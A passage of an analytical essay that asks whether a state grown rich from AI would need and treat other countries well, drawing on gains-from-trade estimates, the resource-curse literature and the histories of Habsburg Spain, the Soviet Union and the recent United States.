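A hegemon that sold AI to the world would resemble an oil exporter in the respect Beblawi thought most important, because foreigners would pay the rent. It could also withstand losing a customer. Huang values the Chinese market that NVIDIA has left at about $100 billion a year. Yet the company's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and it forecast a rise to $130 billion a quarter with no data center computing sales to China. It could do without the world's second-largest economy because so many other buyers wanted its chips. Ross and Voeten describe oil exporters in much the same position,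 though NVIDIA's may depend on an unusual boom.

Such a hegemon would have to be more careful than an oil exporter in other ways. Its lead would erode within months if it stopped investing. Every time it cut off a customer, the others would also have a reason to move to models that nobody can switch off, and changing AI models takes far less time than replacing a country's cars and power stations.

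A hegemon that used AI mainly to produce goods and services at home would differ from an oil exporter because foreigners would not be paying it. Its government might still become independent of its citizens if it could tax or own firms that needed few workers. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that such firms could still have customers after most people lost their wages, because companies, governments and rich individuals could buy from one another and exclude everyone else. A government that could rely on this trade would be freer than any oil ruler, who still needs foreign customers.

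The record of oil exporters is a poor guide to how a government whose AI income came from production at home would treat other countries. Oil exporters want foreign investment and market access, and they get both without making concessions. This government might care about neither, depending on how much it still gained from trade.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the share of American AI income that comes from abroad. Just over half of NVIDIA's revenue comes from the giant cloud companies, most of which are American, but those companies rent out computing power to customers around the world. A foreign buyer's address also does not always show where the users are. Huamani and Rugaber describe a Singapore company, Megaspeed, whose advanced chips supplied computing power that Chinese firms used remotely. The United States clearly earns AI income both abroad and at home, but the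 proportions are unknown.

The share of AI income that comes from abroad may also change. As long as many of the factories and skilled workers that AI needs are in other countries, American companies can profit by selling AI to the businesses that own those factories and employ those workers. If robots could do the same work in America, more of the income would come from production at home. The comparison with oil would then become less useful, and at the same time other countries would lose what they had to offer.

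## How much would an AI-rich state still gain from trade and foreign labor?

By most standard estimates, the United States would lose 1 to 8 percent of its income if it stopped all foreign trade, though some recent estimates exceed 20 percent. Economists call this avoided loss the gains from trade. According to the self-sufficiency argument, AI would shrink these gains until a hegemon lost little by alienating other states. Whether it would depends on which imports machines can replace, and on whether a much richer country would still care about a loss that had grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of its income.

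### Why the better producer still trades

A country can gain by importing even things it makes better than anyone else. *The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) compares trade to a technology that turns what a country produces into what it wants to consume. The country specializes in what it is relatively good at, which economists call its comparative advantage, and exchanges the results for everything else.

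Suppose that an hour of machine time in the hegemon makes either 100 doses of medicine or 50 shirts, while an hour of work abroad makes either 1 dose or 5 shirts. The hegemon is better at making both, but it gives up 2 doses for every shirt it makes, while foreign workers give up only a fifth of a dose. If they trade one dose for one shirt, the hegemon gives up half as many doses for each shirt, and foreign workers get five doses for an hour's work instead of one.

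The hegemon gains only because its machine time is scarce. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour to own and run and sews 50 shirts an hour. Each shirt then costs 20 cents to sew at home, so a foreign worker who sews five shirts an hour can earn at most $1 an hour by supplying the hegemon. If the machine's cost falls to $1 an hour, the worker can earn at most 10 cents an hour, and the hegemon saves at most 2 cents on each shirt it imports. Shipping a shirt costs more than that, so the trade stops even though the foreign worker still has a comparative advantage in shirts.

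The most a country can save by importing a product is what it would cost to make it at home. Cheap machines therefore reduce the gains from importing anything that machines can make, but they have much less effect on the gains from other imports.

### What trade is worth to the United States

Many of the standard models of trade lead to the same simple formula, as Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed. As a share of current income, the gains from trade are

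G = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

where λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own goods and ε is the size of the trade elasticity. An elasticity of 5 means that when the cost of importing rises by 1 percent, imports fall by about 5 percent relative to domestic goods. A country gains little from trade if it imports little or if it can easily replace what it imports.

In the United States in 2000, the share of spending that went to domestic goods, λ, was 0.93. With a trade elasticity of 5, the country would keep 0.93^(1/5), or 98.6 percent, of its income if trade ended, so its gains from trade were about 1.4 percent of income. With an elasticity of 10, they were 0.7 percent.

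An import share of 7 percent looks low because Arkolakis and colleagues divided imports by all spending, including what companies spend on materials and parts, rather than by GDP. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare 2018) puts the share at about 8 percent in 2014, when imports were 14 percent of GDP. That figure leaves out foreign inputs in American-made goods, such as a German transmission in a car built in the United States. Including them raises the share to 12.1 percent and, with an elasticity of 5, raises the gains from trade from 1.7 percent of income to about 2.5 percent.

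The gains from trade depend more on the trade elasticity than on the import share. If imports are 8 percent of spending, the gains are 4.1 percent of income with an elasticity of 2 but only 0.7 percent with an elasticity of 12. The usual figure of 5 is the median in a review of published estimates. In *Trade Models, Trade Elasticities, and the Gains from Trade*, Simonovska and Waugh fitted several models to the same prices and trade flows. Horwich (2025), in *Richer economic models imply much larger welfare gains from international trade*, reports that the more detailed models implied gains about 50 percent larger than the simplest ones.

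Countries have rarely stopped trading altogether, so there is little direct evidence for testing the formula. Ossa and Redding cite an estimate that the 1808 embargo on international shipping cost the United States about 5 percent of its GDP. Another study found that Japan gained at most 8 or 9 percent when it opened to trade in the nineteenth century.

Trade is already worth much less to the United States than to most of its partners. By one calculation, the United States would lose 1.7 percent of its income if it stopped trading with all other countries, and Belgium would lose 7.7 percent.

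### Imports that are hard to replace

A single average elasticity can hide a few imports that an economy badly needs. Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, therefore calculated the gains industry by industry. With two industries, the formula becomes

G = 1 − λ₁^(s₁/ε₁) × λ₂^(s₂/ε₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of spending that go to each industry. Suppose that a country divides its spending equally between the two and imports a tenth of what it buys in both. The elasticity is 9.5 in one industry and 0.5 in the other. The average is 5, and the simple formula gives gains of 2.1 percent. The industry formula gives 10.5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the industry whose imports are hard to replace.

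Ossa applied this method to 251 traded industries in 49 large economies and the rest of the world. The median economy was 56 percent richer than it would have been without trade, whereas the simple formula put the difference at 17 percent. Losing that 56 percent gain would reduce current income by 36 percent.

On average, a tenth of the industries accounted for roughly nine tenths of the gains from trade. If the same is true of a hegemon, AI could replace its imports in most industries without much reducing its dependence on other countries. To become self-sufficient, it would also have to replace the few imports that matter most.

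But Ossa's estimates do not reliably identify those imports. The lowest elasticity is for lace, ribbons and other trimmings, which no economy needs to survive. Giri, Yi and Yilmazkuday studied 20 sectors in 21 rich countries and found that differences between sectors do not always increase the gains from trade.

Imports are easier to replace over several years than right away. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates that the elasticity of trade with respect to tariffs is 0.76 in the short run and rises to about 2 over seven to ten years. Both figures are well below the usual value of 5.

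Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?*, then worked out how slow adjustment affects the gains from trade. In the short run, the response to a tariff depends on how readily buyers switch between existing products. The response grows later because companies enter or leave markets, not because buyers find foreign products easier to replace. Boehm and colleagues therefore use both responses to calculate the elasticity for the formula. With a short-run response of 1.25 and a long-run response of 2, the elasticity is only 0.4, which implies that trade makes the United States 25 to 30 percent richer than it would be without trade.

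This result depends heavily on the short-run figure. If it were 1 instead of 1.25, the calculated gains would be infinite, and the main estimate from 2023 was below 1. The study gives good reason to think that the standard estimates are too low, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

The table gives the main estimates for the United States, all expressed as a share of current income.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Loss if all US trade ended |
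|---|---|---|
| Arkolakis and colleagues | One elasticity for all imports, between 5 and 10 (data for 2000) | 0.7–1.4% |
| Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare | One elasticity of 5 (2014) | 1.7% |
| Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare | Different elasticities for different industries (2008) | 4.4% |
| Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare | The same, and companies also import materials and parts (2008) | 8.3% |
| Boehm and colleagues | Companies enter and leave markets slowly (2006) | 20–23% |

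Ossa and Redding calculate that a loss of 2 to 8 percent of GDP would have equaled $4,400 to $17,700 per American household in 2024. Even on the lower estimates, trade is worth a good deal to the United States today.

### A smaller share of a larger income

Suppose a hegemon has an income of 100 and its gains from trade are 2 percent of this. AI then raises its income to 1,000, while the gains fall to 0.5 percent of income. The gains have risen from 2 to 5, so the hegemon has two and a half times as much to lose, but it would feel the loss less.

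Which of these matters depends on what the hegemon could get by mistreating other states. Suppose it could seize a foreign mine worth 3 but would lose all its trade as a result. It would have a net gain of 1 at the lower income and a net loss of 2 at the higher income. When the prize is a fixed sum, the absolute gain from trade matters, so growth gives the hegemon more reason to treat other states well.

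But governments often break rules for the sake of security, prestige, ideology or freedom of action, and a richer country can afford to pay more for these. If the hegemon would give up 1 percent of its income to escape the authority of an international court, it would pay 1 when its income is 100 and 10 when its income is 1,000. At the lower income, it would accept the court's authority to avoid losing trade worth 2, but at the higher income it would reject that authority even if it lost trade worth 5. The choice depends on the loss as a share of income, which has fallen from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

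The sovereignty costs that Ross and Voeten studied in oil exporters are of this second kind. The share of income therefore probably better predicts whether a hegemon will accept binding rules, while the absolute amount better predicts whether it will plunder for profit. The absolute amount also matters to importers and exporters, because they count their profits in dollars and can lobby the government to protect them.

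The hegemon's percentage gain from trade could fall even if it imported as much as before. With an elasticity of 5, a country that spends 9.6 percent of its money on imports gains 2 percent from trade. The gain drops to 0.5 percent if imports shrink to 2.5 percent of spending. It also drops to 0.5 percent if imports stay at 9.6 percent but the elasticity rises to 20 because machines can now make close substitutes at home. In the second case, the hegemon would look as dependent as before in the trade statistics, even though it had lost three quarters of its gain from trade.

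The formula cannot predict which of these will happen. It assumes that labor is the only input to production and that each country has a fixed amount of it, but AI matters here because the number of machines that do people's work can grow.

A hegemon that gains from trade has a reason to keep trading, but not necessarily on fair terms. A large country can use tariffs to push down the prices paid to its foreign suppliers. In a model by Ossa, described by Ossa and Redding, the tariff that would benefit a country most if nobody retaliated averages about 62 percent. When every country imposes such tariffs, all can end up poorer, and negotiating an end to the trade war could raise incomes by up to 3.6 percent on average. Countries accept limits on their tariffs partly to avoid that outcome. A hegemon with little to fear from retaliation would have less reason to accept them.

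*Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal 2026) reports that the United States raised its average tariff from 2.4 to 9.6 percent in 2025. It estimates that the net effect on the US economy was between a gain of 0.10 percent and a loss of 0.13 percent of GDP, depending on whether the tariffs improved the prices at which the country trades. American buyers bore most of the cost, but wage gains and tariff revenue largely offset it for the country as a whole. These are short-run estimates, and losing some trade costs much less than losing all of it. Still, even without AI, the United States could treat its trading partners considerably worse at almost no net cost to itself.

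### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A hegemon might also come to see trade as a threat to its lead. Forethought's 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world explains how.

A country cannot simply use its output to make more workers today, but it could if AI and robots were able to do all mental and physical work. These workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and growth would keep speeding up.

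Suppose the leading country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's and both follow the same growth path. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent a year, the second country is 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind, but as growth speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap in size. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, and its economy is 128 times as large.

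This calculation leaves out trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. The essay describes this as plausible for the United States, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 percent. The precedent is weak, since Britain started from 1 percent and took four centuries.

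No country could make every essential product by itself either, and computer chips are the essay's main example. In its hypothetical scenario, a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its former level in every country, a far greater loss than any estimated in the table. But an economy that doubled every year, or even every week, would soon recover the loss, and the leader could also withdraw from trade gradually.

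The essay gives more weight to the objection that technology spreads. Copying an invention is easier than making it, and American companies would want to sell their AI and robots abroad. The essay concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading, which would require its government to ban sales that made its own citizens richer. According to the essay, such an effort would be most likely if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian countries, or if a small group had seized power in the leading country. A hegemon's willingness to cut itself off would then depend partly on who governed it, as in the domestic-autonomy argument.

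One critic of the essay replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed while foreign engineers worked at human speed, their copies would be obsolete before the engineers finished them. This assumes that other countries have no comparable AI to help them copy. Freely downloadable models are now about three months behind the leading ones, though three months could be a long lag if technology advanced that fast.

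If the essay is right, the formula for the gains from trade leaves out an important motive, because it measures only a country's own income. A government that wanted to stay ahead might give up some income to keep others from catching up. It would then have a reason to exclude other countries from trade, which would be worse for them than if it were indifferent to them.

The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. *AI meets trade* (2026), a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per person over the next decade. An income that grows by 2 percent a year takes 116 years to increase tenfold, and with another 0.95 points it still takes 79 years.

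One reason for doubt is that production needs many things at once. Suppose machines can do 80 percent of the work in an economy at almost no cost, but nothing can speed up or replace the other 20 percent. Even if everyone moves to that remaining work, output can rise only fivefold.

The OECD study forecasts the next ten years, while Forethought's essay is about an economy in which machines can already do all the work. AI has advanced quickly since the study came out in March 2026, but mostly in work done on computers, and that progress is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build mines and factories. If growth stays close to the OECD's range, the United States will probably keep much of its present stake in trade for decades. The study also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still benefit from cheaper imports made with it.

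### What happens to foreign labor

A country that imports a shirt is in effect hiring the person who sewed it. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare use this idea to treat all trade as an exchange of labor, capital and land. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day in a developing country with an American who earns $150. A machine that did the same work for $3 a day would eliminate the developing country's wage advantage. It could do so even at a somewhat higher cost, because the buyer would save on shipping and avoid managing a long supply chain.

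Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's estimates give a rough idea of how much low-wage labor contributes to America's gains from trade. The gains in 2011 were 1.5 percent of income if labor and capital from every foreign country are equally easy to replace, and 2.3 percent in a model that lets this vary by country. Most of the difference appeared after 1995, as the United States imported more from China, whose labor and capital are harder to replace with American ones. If AI made Chinese labor as easy to replace as any other foreign country's, the United States might lose about a third of its gains from trade.

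*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could reverse poorer countries' development strategies based on cheap labor and increase inequality between countries. According to newer research cited in the same paper, automation may affect fewer jobs in poorer countries at first, but these countries also have less of the infrastructure they would need to benefit from AI.

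*What will AI do to global inequality* uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, in which countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in abundance. Poor countries have many workers for each machine, so they export goods that take a lot of labor. If machines could do the same work, rich countries would in effect have plenty of labor too, and this reason for trade would weaken. The evidence so far is limited to scattered findings, such as those on Indian call centers, and cannot show what much more capable AI would do.

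Demand for foreign labor may well rise before it falls, because AI that can think but not handle objects still depends on workers and factories in other countries. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. During such a period, the hegemon would gain more from trade than it does now. It would stop needing those workers only once robots were capable and cheap, so the self-sufficiency argument depends at least as much on progress in robotics as in AI.

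### What stays scarce

Machines cannot make more of a mineral that occurs only in other countries. NBER's *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?* contrasts such minerals with wheat, which the United States can grow itself. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare expect natural resources to add little to the American gains from trade because the country has so many of its own. They would add more to the gains of a hegemon without oil or important metals.

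AI could make minerals more important even to the United States. Suppose a car costs $20,000, of which $2,000 pays for raw materials. If AI and robots cut all the other costs by 95 percent, the car costs $2,900, and materials make up 69 percent of its price instead of 10 percent. People would also buy more cars at that price, which would push up the price of ore. The hegemon would then be paying rent to the owners of the mines.

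The hegemon would want those minerals, but it would not necessarily treat their owners well. It would need foreign engineers and factory workers to cooperate to benefit from their labor, but it could extract minerals without their owners' cooperation. In de Soysa and colleagues' model, the cost of ruling a foreign population is one reason importers buy oil instead of seizing it. If robots could run and guard a mine, that cost would fall. A country with only ore to offer may therefore be less safe than one with skilled people.

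Land and sites for power stations are less of a constraint for a country as large as the United States, though a small AI-rich state would run short of both much sooner. In the long run, even the Earth's supply of energy may not be a limit. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, according to Forethought's essay. A country with a large enough lead in technology might collect some of the rest in space without using anyone else's territory. It is unclear whether it could take more than its proportional share before other countries followed.

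Advanced chips, by contrast, are scarce because few companies know how to make them or the machines they require. The United States relies on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan because nobody else can do their work as well. AI might eventually reproduce their knowledge. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar estimate that trade takes seven to ten years to adjust fully to a change in tariffs. AI might shorten this considerably, but until it did, the hegemon would suffer badly from a sudden break with its suppliers.

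Foreign customers are worth having only if they can pay, and in the long run a country pays for its imports with exports or by selling assets such as land and company shares. If the hegemon bought nothing from other countries, they would eventually have no money to buy its AI. Individual American companies would still want every sale they could get. But if the rest of the world produced only 1 percent of global output, spending its entire income on the hegemon's products would add only about 1 percent to what the hegemon's companies could sell at home. The best remaining customers would probably be countries with ore to sell.

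## Have great powers behaved worse when they needed others less?

Most oil exporters are small or middling states, so their record may not show what a hegemon would do with rents. Three great powers are closer comparisons: Habsburg Spain, which lived partly on American silver; the Soviet Union, which sold oil at the high prices of the 1970s; and the United States, which has long depended less on trade than most countries. All three differed from their rivals in many ways besides income, so they cannot establish a general rule. They can still show how rents or independence affected particular decisions, and one clear exception would disprove the claim that a great power always behaves worse when it trades little.

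### Spain's wars on credit

By the mid-1500s, Spanish colonists were mining the world's largest silver deposits at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia. Private entrepreneurs ran the mines, and the Crown took a fifth of what they produced. The Crown was therefore more like a government taxing private AI companies than a Gulf monarchy selling its own oil.

*Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (Drelichman and Voth 2008) estimates that silver supplied about 15 percent of Crown revenue in the third quarter of the sixteenth century and 20 to 25 percent later, with a peak of 29 percent in 1587–89. Taxpayers still supplied most of the revenue, so Spain never came near the point where the ruler in the earlier example could profit by mistreating them. Silver gave the Crown more freedom mainly by helping it borrow.

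The king of Castile, the dominant Spanish kingdom, could raise new taxes only with the consent of the Cortes, an assembly in which 18 cities voted. Drelichman and Voth describe how he got around this requirement.

1. Genoese bankers lent him money for a war, because regular silver shipments made it likely that he could repay much of it.
2. He spent the money without asking the Cortes.
3. When the debts outgrew the silver and the existing taxes, he suspended payments.
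4. He then asked the Cortes for higher taxes, at a time when a refusal could lose the war and when influential bondholders in the cities wanted their money back.

Philip II suspended payments on his debts in 1575, then asked for three times as much from the main sales tax to pay for his war against Dutch rebels. While the cities stalled, his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, which had been loyal to him, and the revolt spread. The Cortes then doubled the tax and got hardly any control over spending in return. By 1598 the Crown's long-term debt was seven times its yearly revenue, whereas Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than about twice his yearly revenue.

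The Cortes did better after 1588, when Philip's Armada failed to invade England and the defeat cost him about a year's revenue. It attached conditions to the next new tax, and a commission from the cities was supposed to enforce them. But the commission never controlled the money, and from the 1620s the king gradually filled it with his own men. After 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

The comparison with England is good evidence that silver made Spain's wars larger, but weaker evidence that it made Spanish kings want to fight them. Charles V, Philip's father, borrowed heavily to bribe his way to the throne of the Holy Roman Empire in 1519, a generation before Potosí produced any silver. French kings, who had no silver mines, fought him repeatedly. The Spanish Crown had also brought the nobility, the Church and the courts under its control before the silver arrived, so little besides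 the Cortes could hold it back. Drelichman and Voth concede that nobody can tell how the contest between the king and the Cortes would have ended without the silver.

Spain therefore supports the domestic-autonomy argument, but it does not test the self-sufficiency argument, because the Crown could not fight without foreign bankers. The Crown treated them better than its repeated defaults suggest. In a later book, *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth describe loan contracts that reduced the king's payments in bad times, and find that the lenders did well overall. The king needed these bankers for his next war, and they could refuse to lend.

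The Spanish Crown kept fighting for decades after the silver ran short in the early seventeenth century, stretching its taxes to the limit. Mexico, by contrast, joined the world trading system within a few years of the fall in oil prices in the 1980s. One likely reason for the difference is that Spain's Cortes, which might have stopped the wars, had already lost most of its power when the silver ran short. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos estimate that Spanish income per person was almost 40 percent higher in 1600 than it would have been without the silver, but 40 percent lower by 1750.

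An AI-rich government could also borrow against rents it had not yet collected. The small sums the US government now gets from AI are therefore less reassuring than they seem, although it can already borrow a great deal without AI rents.

### The Soviet Union during the oil boom

The Soviet Union traded little for its size. Exports and imports each equaled only 4 percent of its national product in 1985, according to Wikipedia's *Foreign Trade of Soviet Union* (2017). But it sold oil for hard currency, such as dollars, that it could spend in the West. The CIA's *Soviet Oil Trade in 1982-83* (1984) estimates that these sales rose from $430 million in 1970 to nearly $15 billion in 1982, although the volume only doubled. By then oil accounted for more than half of the country's hard-currency earnings from exports other than major weapons. The state owned the oil, so the money went straight to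 the government.

Moscow gained little political leverage from selling oil to the West. It was a fairly small supplier and had to match OPEC's prices, and the CIA saw no sign that it manipulated prices or quantities for political ends. Its allies in Eastern Europe depended on it for most of their oil, yet they paid less than Western buyers, a discount worth about $12 billion a year in 1980 and 1981. The discount was partly accidental, because the allies' price followed the average world price of the previous five years. But Moscow clearly accepted a large loss of income to keep its allies stable. When it needed more hard currency in 1982, it cut deliveries to Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria by about 10 percent.

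Soviet policy in poorer countries became bolder in the 1970s, but Moscow mostly sent weapons and airlifted Cuban soldiers. Then, in December 1979, it invaded Afghanistan. *Oil Fueled?* (2013) suggests that oil money helped cause the invasion. In March 1979 the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, had firmly rejected sending troops. The price of oil rose from $17.50 a barrel in January to $40 in November, while the same men stayed in charge. *Oil Fueled?* compares these leaders to lottery winners. They overruled their senior generals, gave the army less than a day for practical preparations and expected to pacify Afghanistan within a year or two at most.

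The windfall was smaller than the article implies, though its timing is striking. The article refers to tens of billions of dollars, whereas CIA (1982) estimates show hard-currency oil earnings rising from $5.7 billion in 1978 to $9.6 billion in 1979. The effect of oil is also hard to isolate, because the Iranian revolution both raised the oil price and deprived the United States of an important ally. Soviet leaders may have responded to American weakness, not to their own wealth. They may also have wanted to remove Hafizullah Amin, who had seized power in Kabul in September 1979, though the article gives good reasons to doubt that this required an invasion.

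A comparison with other crises in countries under Soviet influence counts further against a simple link between oil money and force.

| Crisis | Soviet oil income at the time | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | Before the boom | Invaded |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Before the boom | Invaded |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | $9.6 billion in hard currency, rising fast | Invaded |
| Poland, 1980–81 | About $12 billion a year | Held exercises near the border, but did not invade |
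| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Reduced by the price collapse of 1985–86 | Did not intervene |

Moscow used force in Europe before it had much oil money and held back in Poland when it had the most. *Oil Fueled?* replies that the war in Afghanistan may have used up Moscow's willingness to intervene elsewhere, and that Poland's government made an invasion unnecessary by imposing martial law. Both points are plausible, but they show how much besides oil affected these decisions.

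### When the oil money ran short

Oil prices collapsed in late 1985 and 1986 after Saudi Arabia stopped limiting its production to support them. In *USSR* (1986), a research paper from May of that year, the CIA expected that the Soviet Union's ability to import goods for hard currency would fall by about a third. The agency doubted that a greater need for Western credit would make Moscow more accommodating, and expected at most small gestures, such as milder rhetoric and easier emigration for Soviet Jews. Less than four years later, the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

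Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet Union broke up, explains this in *The Soviet Collapse* by the Soviet need for grain and loans. He notes that the state's grain purchases at home stayed at about 65 million tons a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the urban population grew by 80 million. Oil paid for the imported grain that made up the difference. When oil income fell, the government borrowed instead. In 1989 it sought a large loan from a group of 300 banks, but only five agreed to take part.

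That left Western governments, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, needed about $100 billion from them. In Gaidar's account, sending tanks against the Polish opposition would have ended any chance of getting the money, and the Poles knew this. When Soviet forces tried to regain control of the Baltic states in January 1991, Western governments again made clear that Gorbachev would not get the credit if he used force.

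Gaidar probably exaggerates the role of oil. His lecture puts the loss from the price collapse at about $20 billion a year, more than the CIA's estimate of all Soviet hard-currency oil earnings in 1983. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* argues that the Afghan war and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which reduced tax revenue, did more damage to the budget. A review in City Journal faults Gaidar for explaining the collapse by economics alone and treating dissidents such as Andrei Sakharov as minor figures. Gorbachev may also have been unwilling to use force even if it had carried no penalty.

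Even so, this is the clearest of the three cases in which a great power held back partly because it needed something from others. The overall trade figures did not show this need. Soviet imports were only 4 percent of national product, but the country could not feed its cities without them. This is consistent with Ossa's estimates, in which a few imports account for most of the gains from trade. If AI and robots let a hegemon replace imports like these, other states could not restrain it the way Western lenders restrained Gorbachev.

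### Beckley's forecast for the United States

In *Rogue Superpower* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Michael Beckley makes the fullest case that the United States will behave worse as it needs others less. He begins with the period before 1945. By the 1880s the United States was the richest country in the world, with the largest consumer market, vast natural resources and no major threats. It kept some of the world's highest tariffs, avoided international institutions and expanded its territory aggressively. Beckley says it had formed only one alliance, with France during the Revolutionary War.

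Beckley expects two trends to make the country that independent again. One is aging. Over the following 50 years, the number of people aged 20 to 49 will grow by 10 percent in the United States but shrink by an average of 16 percent in most other large economies. Russia and China will then struggle to pay for both pensions and armies, so Washington will have less need of allies against them.

The other trend is automation. Automated factories at home would replace foreign supply chains, and software would replace foreign call centers. Drones and missiles would do some of the work of troops abroad. By the essay's calculation, the United States could buy 6,500 stealth drones for the price of one aircraft carrier. The military part of the argument matters because allies supply not only goods but also bases, which estimates of the gains from trade leave out.

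Beckley describes the country that would result as "aggressive, heavily armed, and entirely out for itself". It would judge other countries by whether they created American jobs or removed threats to American territory, and most would be irrelevant to it. This picture, which involves more neglect than plunder, is close to what the self-sufficiency argument predicts.

In *The Age of American Unilateralism*, a sequel in the same journal, Beckley (2025) reports that exports make up 11 percent of American GDP, against a world average of 30 percent, and that a third of them go to Canada and Mexico. However, export share is a poor measure of independence, as the Soviet case shows. Beckley himself lists goods for which the United States relies on China, including generic drugs, rare earths, basic chemicals and simple chips.

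Beckley argues that great wealth has come from open trade, never from closed economies, and that a United States that withdrew to its own hemisphere would be poorer and more likely to face war. *A Free World That Works* (Beckley, 2025) proposes that Washington use its low dependence on other countries to bargain with them rather than act alone. It would offer access to its market only to countries that spent more on defense, opened their own markets and cut ties with China and Russia in critical industries. The hegemon would still cooperate with others, but on terms it could largely dictate.

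### Generous in the 1950s

In the 1950s, exports were only about 4 to 5 percent of American GDP, less than half of today's share. Yet the United States gave dozens of countries security guarantees and easy access to its market. The foreign policy scholar Kori Schake points out that no other victor in war had tried to share the spoils so widely. The United States did not treat every country well, and it helped organize the 1953 coup in Iran. But its treatment of its allies is enough to disprove the simple claim that trading little makes a great power behave badly.

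Beckley's explanation is the Soviet threat. By the early 1950s the Soviet Union had twice the military strength of continental Western Europe, and communist parties won up to 40 percent of the vote in some major Western democracies. The United States needed strong partners and paid for them. In the earlier inequality, T (the value of other states' cooperation) was large in the 1950s because allies could help against a rival, even though they sold the United States very little.

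This answer is convincing, but it narrows the self-sufficiency argument a good deal. The argument holds only if AI replaces foreign goods and workers, and the hegemon either has no dangerous rival or can deal with one alone.

The explanation fits the period after the Cold War less well. It implies that the United States would lose interest in its partners once the Soviet Union was gone. The United States did fight several wars of choice, but NATO also took in new members, and China joined the World Trade Organization. Beckley acknowledges this expansion and attributes it to the afterglow of victory. If a change in what a country needs can take 25 years to affect its conduct, the explanation is very hard to test.

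China's rise poses a similar problem. A powerful rival should have made allies valuable again, but Steil argues in *Reading Schmitt in Beijing* that China's rise provoked the American turn away from liberal policies. Beckley claims in his sequel that many allies have let their armed forces decline and now receive more help from the United States than they give it. If he is right, this could reconcile the two periods, because a rival would give a great power reason to treat its allies well only while they were useful against that rival.

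### Does recent conduct fit?

Much of what Washington has done since January 2025 looks like Beckley's forecast. That year President Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland, suggested taking back the Panama Canal and withdrew from the Paris climate accords and the World Health Organization, as Keohane and Nye recount in Kritik Bakış. In 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president and went to war with Iran, and Trump spoke of "taking Cuba" next, according to The New York Times' *The United States Is No Longer the Leader of the Free World*.

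The match is less impressive than it seems, because Beckley wrote near the end of Trump's first term and was partly describing policies already under way. The United States also had not suddenly become more independent by 2025. It still traded far more, relative to its economy, than in the 1950s, and automation had replaced only a small part of what it bought abroad. Policy changed within weeks of a new president taking office, much faster than dependence on other countries changes.

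Beckley calls Trump "more accelerant than architect" of the change and points to domestic causes. Between 2000 and 2020, one in three American factory jobs disappeared, and nearly all net job growth went to the richest fifth of zip codes. Many of the places that lost out carry extra weight in elections. This may explain the tariffs well, but it makes them a reaction to trade that many voters experienced as harmful, not a sign that the country no longer gained from trade.

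Public opinion is also a problem for the domestic-autonomy argument, which assumes that citizens would restrain their leaders. In surveys that Beckley cited in 2020, more than 60 percent of Americans wanted their country simply to look after itself, and nearly 80 percent favored tariffs to prevent job losses. Because voters already wanted many such policies, a president did not need rents from AI or any other source to pursue them.

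The historian Robert Kagan (2026) argues in *America vs. the World* that the American-led order ended because the United States no longer wished to sustain it, not because it lacked the means. Kagan and Beckley may both be right. A country that depends little on others can mistreat them without much harm to itself, but its leaders still have to choose to do so. If so, AI would reduce the harm that a policy like Trump's does to the United States, without making any president more likely to want such a policy.

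In these three cases, the great power faced a serious rival most of the time. The main exception is the United States between the Soviet collapse and the rise of China, which makes those years the closest precedent for an AI-rich hegemon. In that period the United States supported the growth of international institutions and also invaded Iraq. But it did not live on rents, and it was buying more from abroad. No great power has yet had large rents, little need for foreign goods and no serious rival at the same time.

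## If a state needed little from others, what might still make it treat them well?

A government can have reasons to look after people it does not need. The best evidence on those reasons comes from oil-rich dictatorships, where some rulers built schools and hospitals for the whole population and others built almost nothing. A hegemon that did not need other states would be in a similar position toward foreigners, except that it would have less to fear from them.

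### Why some oil rulers share

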